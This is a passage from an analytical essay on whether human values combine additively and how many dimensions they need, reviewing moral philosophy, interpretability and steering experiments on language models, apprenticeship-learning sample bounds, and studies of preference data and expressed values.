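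The judgment becomes linear with a third dimension, n = h × (1 − c), which is 1 for harm without consent and 0 otherwise. The judgment is then −n. The same method works for any judgment about yes-or-no features if every combination that matters has its own dimension. Six features may need up to 63 dimensions, and 20 features up to 1,048,575. A rule with that many weights amounts to a list of verdicts. A single dimension is also enough if it is the verdict itself, as in the earlier example of punishment and guilt. The claim that values combine linearly is therefore informative only if the dimensions are few and chosen without looking at the verdicts.

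### Additivity and its critics

Moral philosophers have argued for over a century about whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) uses the term "organic unities" for wholes where it is not. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives and mere consciousness each have little value, but that the enjoyment of beauty has a great deal. He also suggested that a crime followed by punishment might be less bad than the crime alone, even though the punishment is itself an evil. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives a more everyday example, in which a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well beats a team of brilliant individualists.

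*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticizes arguments that assume moral factors add up. One such argument comes from James Rachels, who described two men who will each inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees him slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Kagan objects that this follows only if a factor that matters in one case matters in every case. That would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to a total, but factors may combine in other ways. Killing may ordinarily be much worse than letting die, yet no worse when done in self-defence against an aggressor. Self-defence would then act as a multiplier of zero, as consent does in the table.

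Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He defends holism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. In ethics, the pleasure an act gives usually counts in favour of the act, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes the torture worse. If Dancy is right, no value has a fixed weight, or even a fixed sign.

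Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses Larry Temkin's more radical idea that the factors that matter when we compare two options may depend on which two they are. In that case, an option might have no score of its own. A projection gives every option a single number, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The comparisons Temkin describes may break this rule, and if they do, no direction could represent them.

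Additivity also has defenders. According to *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, it is appealing because it is simple and explains why competing considerations seem to pull in different directions when we deliberate. There are at least three ways to reconcile additivity with cases like consent.

Moore keeps the value of each part fixed and adds a term for the whole. Harm then contributes −1 whether or not the person consents, and the combination of harm and consent contributes +1. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends the image of weighing reasons on a scale against the objection that weights vary with context. On such a view, harm has weight 1 − c, which is zero when there is consent, and the scale adds up the weights set by the context. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, but he applies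 it to the ultimate bearers of value, such as what a person desires for its own sake. A defender of this view can reply that harm without consent, rather than harm itself, is an ultimate bearer of disvalue.

These replies describe different moral theories, but in the example they give the same function:

−h + h × c = −(1 − c) × h = −n.

Each reply contains the product of h and c. A philosopher can reasonably care whether this product belongs to the whole, to the weight or to the definition of the part. But an engineer with one direction for harm and another for consent has to compute the product in any case, and adding the two projections with fixed weights won't do that. The replies may well save additivity as a thesis about value, but they don't support using a short list of general values with constant weights.

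How much this matters depends on how often such interactions occur and how large they are, which is an empirical question. Additive rules often predict human judgment well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even crude additive rules, which weight every factor equally, often predict outcomes better than experts do. Additive rules work best when more of each attribute is nearly always better. Consent, desert, promises and self-defence are different because they mainly change the significance of something else.

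### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

A weighted sum also implies that a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. If one life is weighted the same as 10 million dollars, then a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth taking for anything over ten dollars. A higher weight on life raises that amount, but no finite weight rules out every such trade. A rule that ranks options by lives, and uses money only to break ties, is not a weighted sum. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when both quantities vary continuously, no numerical score, including a projection, can represent such an ordering.

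Many people say they hold some values this way. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), call an exchange of a sacred value for a secular one a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Readers condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. In another version, he had to choose which of two sick boys would get a liver, and readers thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

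The outcome is the same whether the administrator saves the boy quickly or slowly, so adding up the values of outcomes cannot explain why readers judged the two cases differently. They were judging what his hesitation revealed about him. One could add a dimension for having considered the exchange, but the list of values would then include facts about how the agent decides.

People's refusals to trade one value against another are weaker evidence that their values really have no exchange rate. Societies set speed limits and safety budgets that trade deaths against time and money, and most people tolerate the results. Tetlock's group also found that some opponents of an organ market relented when told that it was the only way to save lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs. Much of the resistance may therefore be to how the exchange is described. An additive system that described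 its choices honestly would still offend many of the people it was meant to serve.

### Directions for moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a language model, OLMo-2 1B, builds its representation of a moral conflict out of its representations of the conflicting values. The test used 300 short dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, a linear probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, and its weights gave a dilemma direction.

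If this direction were only a mixture of the care and authority directions, it would lie in the plane they span. The squared length of its projection onto that plane measures how much of it lies there, and is 1 for a direction within the plane and 0 for one perpendicular to it.

| Comparison | Share within the plane | Angle to the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma and its own two foundations | 0.118 | 70° |
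| Dilemma and two foundations it does not involve | 0.044 | 78° |
| Random direction and any plane | 0.001 | 88° |

The difference between 12% and 4% is statistically significant (7.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 10.0). The 12% is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer for each dilemma, but averaging over all layers still gives 9% against 4%. The same pattern appears in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and in a model with a different architecture. A dilemma between care and authority therefore does have something in common with those two values in particular.

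The remaining 88% is harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson favors the explanation that it represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two claims. Other moral concerns explain little of it, since all six foundation directions together capture only 10.9% on average over layers, compared with 9.1% for the relevant two. Two less interesting explanations are also possible.

The first is writing style. The foundation directions come from plain statements, while the dilemma directions come from brief stories. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations formed one cluster and the 15 dilemmas another. This separation disappeared when he kept only the part of each direction that lies in the space spanned by the foundation directions. He therefore attributes the separation to style, although elsewhere in the paper he attributes the part he removed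 to conflict.

The second is noise, since each dilemma direction comes from 16 pairs of texts in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Retraining the probes on random resamples of these pairs gave similar directions. Their average cosine similarity to the original was above 0.7 in 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer. But the resamples reuse the same 16 pairs, so they cannot show how much the direction would change with new texts. It could change a lot, because the foundation directions from a handful of published vignettes captured at most about 4% of the original directions for the same foundations. So a share of 12% is not by itself a sign of new structure.

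A simple calculation also points towards style and noise. The foundation directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another. A direction with that cosine to two others has a share of 0.107 in their plane, even though it stands for a third foundation. Dilemma directions have a share of only 0.044 in the planes of unrelated foundations. A change of style or a noisy estimate could explain this, because either would make dilemma directions less similar to all the foundation directions, including the irrelevant ones. Conflict-specific structure may exist as well, but the experiment does not isolate it.

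Care and authority contribute about equally to the part within the plane, and Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the two claims in tension instead of reaching a verdict. But the probes only separated dilemmas from neutral sentences, which doesn't test for a verdict. Texts that mention care and authority about equally would give a balanced direction whatever the model's judgment of the nurse.

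A direct test would use four versions of each story, with care at stake, authority at stake, both, or neither. If the representation is additive, the activations for "both" and "neither" should add up to roughly the same total as those for "care" and "authority". The same comparison on the model's approval of the nurse would show whether its judgment is additive, and the two results could differ. All four versions would have the same style, which would remove one of the confounds.

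### A dial between duty and welfare

Control over a model's moral reasoning might be additive even if its representations are not. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) built a method for blending utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, with deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. A user chooses the proportions, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological, and the method adjusts the model's activations to match.

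It starts with attention heads whose output predicts the labels of both theories in a dataset of moral questions. It then blocks the path from these heads to the units associated with the unwanted theory. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this alone raised the utilitarian share from 62% to 84%, or lowered it to 20% when the researchers blocked the other path. From the activations under these two settings they computed a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d for each affected layer. The fine adjustment changes the activation h by the smallest amount that satisfies

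(d − u) · h = ln(α_D/α_U),

where α_U and α_D are the requested shares and a scaling constant equals 1.

Suppose u = (1, 0, 0), d = (0, 1, 0) and h = (2, 3, 5), and the user wants 80% utilitarianism. The left side is 3 − 2 = 1, and the target is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The smallest change to h that reaches the target gives (3.19, 1.81, 5).

Every change at a given layer is along the single line d − u, because the two shares sum to 1 and the user chooses only one number, though Yuan and colleagues describe this as movement within a two-dimensional subspace. The method also sets the balance to the same value whatever the activation was before. An activation that leaned strongly towards duty because the dilemma involved a solemn promise ends up with the same balance as one from a dilemma about splitting a bill. If duty were instead given a weight of 20%, the result would still depend on how much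 duty is at stake in each case.

The dial is accurate by its own measure. In 495 summaries of everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama-2's utilitarian share differed from the requested share by an average of 2.2 percentage points across 11 settings, compared with 15.1 points when a prompt stated the weights. The average difference was 4.7 points for Vicuna-7B and 8.6 for Yi-1.5-6B.

The measure captures which theory the model names. The prompt makes the model give a verdict and then a reason that begins "From a", followed by the name of a theory. The utilitarian share is the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" relative to that of "deontology". The method chooses which units to block by their alignment with the same two words, so part of its success may be just making one of the words more likely. The study doesn't report whether the verdicts changed.

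Two further checks make it less likely that the effect is purely verbal. People read 100 answers from each model and found that the reason fitted the named theory in 81% of Llama-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. In a separate test, Llama-2 answered a question that named neither theory, choosing between never violating rights and maximising welfare. It chose welfare 73% of the time at a setting of 70%, and 23% of the time at a setting of 30%. This test repeated one general question rather than using a set of cases.

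Even a perfect dial of this kind would not show that a model combines separate values into one judgment. A model could satisfy the measure by reasoning as a utilitarian seven times out of ten and as a deontologist the other three, without ever weighing welfare against duty.

### Steering several values together

Real decisions involve several values at once. If value directions combine additively, adding three vectors should be enough to steer a model towards three values. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, tried this with 21 values that organisations want their AI systems to respect, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. Their dataset consists of workplace scenarios, each labelled with the values at stake.

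Contrasting answers that respect a scenario's values with answers that violate them gave almost the same vector for every value, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models, because the values occur together. To isolate a single value, such as confidentiality, the researchers wrote one prompt that listed all the relevant values and another that left out only that one. They kept a pair of answers only if a judge model found that the first answer respected the omitted value and the second did not, and that both respected at least half of the other values. The average absolute cosine between the resulting vectors was about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

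The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, but they did not control the values separately. Mittal and colleagues compared the change in the target value with the average size of the change in the other values. The ratio was −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, steering towards a value made the model respect it less on average. Noise could explain both the small overlap between the vectors and their failure to work separately. Unrelated errors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, and only 384 pairs of answers remained after selection for Qwen, about 18 per value.

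The next table gives the percentage of scenarios in which an answer respected every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt listing the relevant values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| One vector from all pairs, for every scenario | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Weighted sum of the relevant values' vectors | 60.2 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
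| Prompt and the single vector together | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

If the vectors worked as separate, additive controls, the sum of the relevant ones should do best among the methods without a prompt. Instead, the sum did slightly worse than a single vector applied regardless of which values are at stake. The two methods also weight the vectors differently, so the comparison is imperfect. Combining the single vector with the prompt gave the best result in each of these columns, but the gain over the prompt alone was statistically significant only in Phi.

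Without any intervention, the three models respected 87% to 88% of the relevant values, counted one by one, but respected all of them in only 61% to 64% of scenarios. For Qwen, adding the vector to the prompt raised the share of scenarios in which every value was respected by 2.2 points, while the share of individual values respected stayed at 89.4%. The scenario measure matters more to an organisation that wants every value respected. In an average over values, a success in integrity offsets a failure in confidentiality, even though it does not make up for a leaked medical record.

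### Curved representations

The values discussed so far each had a straight direction, but some concepts, like the months of the year, lie on curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the days of the week lie on a closed loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface where hue changes around the bowl and lightness changes with height. Ages and temperatures also lie on smooth, often curved paths. Moving an activation step by step from one day or temperature towards the next changed the output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

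When a model's activations for different values of a quantity lie along a curve, steering in a straight line can go wrong between the endpoints. *The Shape of Beliefs* shows this in a model that reads random numbers and infers their average and spread. The researchers took activations for an average of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. Around the halfway point, the model predicted numbers with the intended average of 500 but far too wide a spread. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread nearly constant. The analogous failure for a human value would be a push towards moderate loyalty that also made the model less sure what loyalty requires.

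Additive evaluation is compatible with curvature, because the formula V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … does not restrict how the model represents the quantity behind each v. Bhalla and colleagues define a type of representation in which each concept has its own curved surface and an activation is the sum of one point from each surface. Curvature is a problem for the narrower proposal that each v is a projection. If courage is best in moderation, between cowardice and recklessness, its contribution to a judgment should rise and then fall, but a projection along a straight path can only keep rising or keep falling. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports another result that bears more directly on adding. The surface for average and spread together is not the sum of the curve for average and the curve for spread, so even these two simple quantities interact in the representation.

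None of this evidence concerns values. It covers days, colours, ages, temperatures and numbers, which have a natural order or cycle that researchers can vary in small steps, and *The Shape of Beliefs* limits its conclusions to numerical settings. Models might represent loyalty and care along curves too, but most studies of value directions could not have detected a curve. They compare the average activation for texts that express a value with the average for texts that do not, and two points always lie on a straight line. To find a curve, researchers would need texts that express the same value at five or six levels of strength.

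## How many dimensions human values need

Estimates of how many values an evaluation draws on range from four to more than three thousand, mainly because researchers count different things: channels in the brain, components of a dataset, or names for values.

### The bottleneck argument

Many people worry that human values are too complicated and inconsistent for a machine to learn. Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that values must be simpler than they look if anyone can learn them at all:

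1. Evolution shaped motivation through a small number of low-bandwidth channels, which let tiny genetic changes alter behaviour locally.
2. A few quantities, perhaps ten, therefore drive human behaviour.
3. The more such quantities there are, the more examples of behaviour a learner needs to infer what someone wants.
4. With 1,000 quantities, a learner would need at least 20 billion examples, which is hopeless. With ten, it would need about 200 times fewer, which may be feasible.
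5. A machine can therefore learn human values only because they have few dimensions.

On this view, inconsistency is a good sign, because compressing many considerations into a few channels loses information. Zarncke is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

The second step does not follow from the first. A commenter on Zarncke's post objects that a simple reward can train complicated values, because what a mind learns also depends on its experience. For example, a language model's basic training objective is to predict the next word. That objective takes one line to write down, but the model needs billions of weights to store what it learns from it. The brain's built-in rewards could be just as simple, and an adult who grew up with a particular family, language and religion could still have complicated values.

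The number of built-in quantities is also unclear. A commenter on *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises a related argument that, because the genome is small, the innate generators of human values are no more complex than "tens or hundreds" of fuzzy face detectors. A few hundred would be closer to Zarncke's hopeless case than to the feasible one.

### What the sample bound assumes

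The figures in the fourth step come from a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes each state of the world by k features between 0 and 1. In the paper's driving example, these include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The expert's reward in a state is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner knows the features but not the weights. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, so γ = 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 about 100.

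The learner should end up with a total reward within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to watch m independent demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The proof starts with the learner's average of each feature's discounted total over the m demonstrations. After rescaling by 1 − γ, the chance that at least one of the k averages is off by more than τ is at most 2k × exp(−2τ²m). Abbeel and Ng require every average to be within ε/(2√k) of its true value before rescaling, so τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting the upper limit on the chance equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

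The factor k at the front comes from squaring that √k, and it accounts for most of Zarncke's ratio. It is also avoidable. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so if every average is off by at most some amount, the total reward is off by at most the same amount, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this to prove a bound for a different algorithm in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

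m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most ε/3. They believe that this part of their analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too. With Zarncke's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds give these numbers of demonstrations:

| Bound | γ | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
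| Syed and Schapire | 0.9 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | 1.8 |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

Under the later bound, multiplying the number of features by a hundred less than doubles the number of demonstrations required, so the third step mostly fails.

The 20 billion figure is also much too high. Zarncke describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. When γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so an ε of 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum lowers Abbeel and Ng's figure for 1,000 features from 21 billion to 2.1 million. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a learner may need far fewer. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moves around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The bound with Zarncke's ε and δ is about a billion demonstrations, but the algorithm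 came close to the expert's performance after a few.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the theorem takes the features as given. A programmer can easily write a rule that detects which lane a car is in. Applying the theorem to human values would require a rule that detects kindness or fairness in any situation, and the bound does not cover learning such a rule. Abbeel and Ng leave constructing the features to later work. They also point out that any reward function is a weighted sum if every combination of state and action has its own feature. As with additive judgments, a small k is informative only if somebody already has the right k features.

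The theorem guarantees that the learner will perform about as well as the expert in the same environment, but not that it will recover the expert's reward. In one two-minute demonstration, a driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm imitated this driving style well, but its weights included a small reward for collisions. A system that learned human values this way could behave well in familiar situations and still have the wrong weights for new ones.

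### Components of preference data

Better evidence for few dimensions comes from data on which answers people prefer. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 pairs of answers, with preferences from people or GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the preferred one. They then ran PCA on the differences and treated each component as a separate small reward model.

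The first component did about as well as a reward direction trained on the same data. On a general benchmark, it picked the better answer 73.5% of the time in a 2-billion-parameter model and 86.9% in an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for the trained direction. For particular qualities, other components did better. In the smaller model, the tenth component picked the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained direction. The components' scores are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components for each quality using the same examples on which they report the scores.

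Most of the best components were among the first 40 of 2,048 or 4,096, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. When the researchers fitted weights for 100 components to five examples of each quality, average accuracy in the smaller model rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. With 100 random directions it rose to 84.8%, so nearly three quarters of the gain came from having many directions to weight rather than from the particular directions used. In the larger model, however, random directions did slightly worse than the single trained direction.

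In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) examine how many dimensions are needed to describe differences between users' preferences. They model each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions, which they learn from many users' choices. The system can then estimate a new user's weights from the answers to only 10 to 20 questions. On the PRISM dataset, using more than six base functions brought diminishing returns.

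The number of dimensions is small partly because the method assumes it is. Language models playing the role of users supplied much of the PRISM data, because too few people in the original dataset had judged the same answers. In a second dataset, the researchers created 84 artificial users by giving each one two traits from a list of seven attributes, such as a taste for long or short answers, so their preferences had few dimensions by design. The base functions from that dataset still helped real people. In a test with 28 volunteers, 15 choices per person were enough to produce answers that the volunteers preferred to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The system had mostly learned the volunteers' preferences about style, such as how formal or elaborate an answer should be.

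Zarncke proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues' system needed far fewer comparisons per user, but only because it had already learned the base functions from other users. An early plateau shows that a person has few weights, but not how much the system had to know before it could use them.

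The smallest count comes from *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which studies what preference training changes inside a model. Keeping only four components of the activations, which hold about 15% of the variance, reproduces nearly the full effect of the training. This result is causal, so it is stronger evidence than a count of components alone. But it measures the change from the original model to the trained one. If the original model already represents politeness, honesty and danger, training may only need to shift a few numbers to make it act on them, even though representing them may take many more.

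### Thousands of expressed values

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that surveys based on lists of six, ten or 19 values explore only a small part of the space of values. They collected 87 values from five well-known frameworks, including Schwartz's, and had language models write questions that bring them out, such as whether one would rather work overtime or delegate. Fifteen models answered in up to 25 languages, and the researchers translated everything into English. They used about a million of these question-answer pairs to train UniVaR, a network that places answers from the same model and language close together.

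The test was to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer. UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best general-purpose text representation and 0.8% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 2.6% on questions unrelated to values, such as requests for code, so it is not simply recognising each model's writing style.

This is good evidence that answers to questions about values differ between models and languages, but it does not show how many dimensions those differences have. In their test, Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that each combination of model and language has its own values, and they do not compare representations with more and fewer dimensions. Their two-dimensional map of the results is enough to show Chinese, Japanese and Korean in one group and German, French and Spanish in another.

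In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied which values come up in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. From 700,000 conversations during one week in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. A language model then named the values that Claude's replies expressed, such as "personal agency" when Claude suggested that an unhappy employee reshape their role. This gave 3,307 values, plus 2,483 that users had stated explicitly.

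Many of the 3,307 values depend on the task. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Autonomy took different forms at work, in medicine and in education. All of Schwartz's values seemed to have counterparts in the collection, which also included many values that his list lacks, especially values about reasoning, such as logical coherence.

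The number of names is a poor measure of the number of dimensions, though. A paint catalogue may list 3,000 colours, but three numbers are enough to specify each one. The names drawn from Claude's conversations also overlap, and "clarity", "transparency" and "thoroughness" would probably get similar scores on many answers. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, those into 26, and those into five. A clustering program can produce any of these numbers, so the data don't show that five is a more accurate count than 3,307.

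Context dependence is a better argument for many dimensions, but it also has another explanation. Respecting a patient's autonomy means asking for consent before an operation, while respecting a pupil's autonomy may mean letting the pupil struggle with a problem for a while. These could be two values, or one value combined with a lot of knowledge about hospitals and schools. In the second case, the number of values stays small, but writing down what autonomy requires would still take a long time.

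### One direction for "elephant"

One commenter on Zarncke's post cites emergent misalignment as further evidence that values have few dimensions, since a few directions often seem to control a model's behavior on many subjects. Another replies that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but that sending a single number to an alien who had never heard of elephants wouldn't explain them.

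The projection onto an elephant direction measures only how strongly a text involves elephants. The weights that produce this number, and those that respond to it, store the facts that elephants are large, have trunks and live in herds. Likewise, the direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) from the toy model measures caring only when used with the network, which turns a text about a sick neighbour into the vector (4, 1, 3) that is projected onto v.

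Two quantities are easy to confuse here. The number of dimensions is how many scores a judgment depends on. Description length is how much information it takes to specify how to compute those scores, and it varies independently of the number of dimensions:

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One score | The number of words in a text | How much a photograph looks like an elephant |
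| Many scores | The brightness of each of a million pixels | How much a photograph looks like each of 10,000 animals |

Description length also depends on what the recipient already has. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The model takes up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, a million times as much. Sending ten value directions to someone who has the model would take only about 80 kilobytes, but anyone else would also need the model to use them.

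The commenter who had cited emergent misalignment largely accepted this and suggested the size of such a model as an upper limit. If an 8-gigabyte model contains a decent approximation of what people mean by "good", then 8 gigabytes are enough to describe it. The true figure must be lower, because the model also stores information about chemistry and football, but nobody knows how much lower. Zarncke also agrees that each dimension may have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. But this gives up much of the original argument, because a learner that starts from nothing has to learn the descriptions as well as the weights.

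Zarncke suggests that constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, works because preferences have few dimensions. Given the same distinction, it could also work because the model has already learned what "harmless" means from its training text, so a few pages are enough to pick out a complicated idea.

The complexity of value thesis is the idea that values have a long description. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, states that if an AI has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further once its programmers have finished, its goals must contain a large amount of information. Complexity here means algorithmic or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

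Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three claims. The first is that what we want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. The second is that attempts to reduce these values to a single principle, such as pleasure, fail. The third is that value is fragile, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

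For the second claim, Yudkowsky offers a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has a much shorter description. This is true of strings picked at random, but human values come from evolution and culture, which may well leave patterns that allow a shorter description. The stronger evidence is that particular attempts to reduce one value to another keep failing. For example, people often say they want freedom because it makes them happy, but somebody who wanted only happiness could find more direct ways to get it.

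The thesis is compatible with low-dimensional values, because a judgment could depend on just ten scores that each take millions of bytes to define. Frankena's list has only a few dozen entries, but Yudkowsky argues that one page of computer code could not define them. Finding ten value directions in a language model would not refute the thesis either, because the model learned about humans from an enormous amount of their writing. An engineer who has such a model still faces the earlier problem of whether a direction tracks the value itself.

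### Variance and importance

The studies that find few dimensions mostly keep the components that explain the most variance. To conclude that the discarded components do not matter, one has to assume that variance measures importance. Suppose four people rate how much they care about three things on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Person | Tradition | Adventure | Freedom from torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
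| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 6 |

PCA finds a single component, (0.71, −0.71, 0), which runs from adventure to tradition and explains all of the variance. Freedom from torture has the highest average rating but gets a weight of zero because everyone gave it the same score, so the component is a poor summary of what these people want even though it fully captures how they differ.

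Schwartz's circle has the same limitation because it describes how priorities correlate across respondents. A value that everyone rated equally highly would have no correlations, so it would have no place on the circle. Respondents in real surveys do not agree perfectly, but the more they agree on a value, the less it contributes to the pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method represents shared values but cannot count them. Suppose all users share 50 values, and every user weights them the same way. The weighted sum of these values is then the same function for everyone, so it takes up one of the six base functions. The method could report six dimensions whether people shared one value or 50. This is harmless for adapting an assistant to individual users, which is the method's purpose, but it means that six is not an estimate of how many values people have.

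One could look at differences between actions instead of between people. A commenter on Zarncke's post imagines running PCA on people's ratings of how good all possible actions are, and guesses that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance. Torture would show up because some actions involve it and others do not, but anything that matters only in rare cases would explain little of the variance.

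For example, suppose two components determine how good an assistant's answers are. One is politeness, which has a variance of 1 across answers. The other is 0 except in one answer out of 10,000, where it is −10 because the answer helps somebody commit a murder. Its variance is about 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01, so politeness explains 99% of the total. An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 95% of the variance would keep politeness and discard the component that distinguishes answers that help with murder.

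Claude's conversations also show a few common values and many rare ones. Huang, Durmus and colleagues found that the five most common values, led by helpfulness and professionalism, make up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the values each occur less than 0.04% of the time. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone was trying to get harmful content, and values such as "ethical boundaries" appeared in those conversations. Some of the rarest values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were the most useful to the researchers because they helped uncover attempts to get around Claude's safety training.

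Luo and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in reward models. When they fitted weights to examples of ordinary chat, the first few components received most of the weight. When they used safety examples, the weight was spread much more evenly over the first 100 components, which could mean that components with little variance matter about as much for safety as those with a lot. But their formula bases each component's weight on how well it predicts the examples, so even weights could also mean that no single component predicts safety well.

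*Alignment is Localized* shows the opposite mismatch between variance and importance. If four components with 15% of the variance account for nearly all of the effect of preference training, the other 85% contributes almost nothing to it. This is a reason to measure what each component does, even when only a few turn out to matter.

To find out how many dimensions are enough, researchers would need to measure how much worse a system's decisions get when some are left out. They could have the system make decisions with only the first five, ten or 50 components of its value representation, and ask people to compare those decisions with the full system's. The cases would have to include rare, high-stakes ones, and researchers should report the largest drop in quality as well as the average. A small number might still be enough, but none of the counts from four to 3,307 comes from such a test.

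## What a target made of a few values would miss

Two research groups have built systems that aim at short lists of values, before anyone had tested how many values are enough. The developers train or steer each system to satisfy a description of values, called its value target. Each target consists of a few numbers attached to the names of values.

### Two systems with short targets

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) write a target as a set of values, each with an intensity from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). A target could be +2 for universalism and −1 for hedonism. They tested 32 values from Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory and lists of rights and duties. They put the target in the prompt because steering through the activations gave only limited control.

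The method measures how strongly an answer expresses a value by comparing it with texts of known intensity. Language models first ranked thousands of texts for each value, and these rankings were used to give each text a score from −10 to 10. A judge model then ranks the new answer among five of these texts, three times, and the answer's position determines its score. These scores are more consistent than ratings requested directly from a model, but their sign still flipped between models for 29% of items, compared with 48% for direct ratings.

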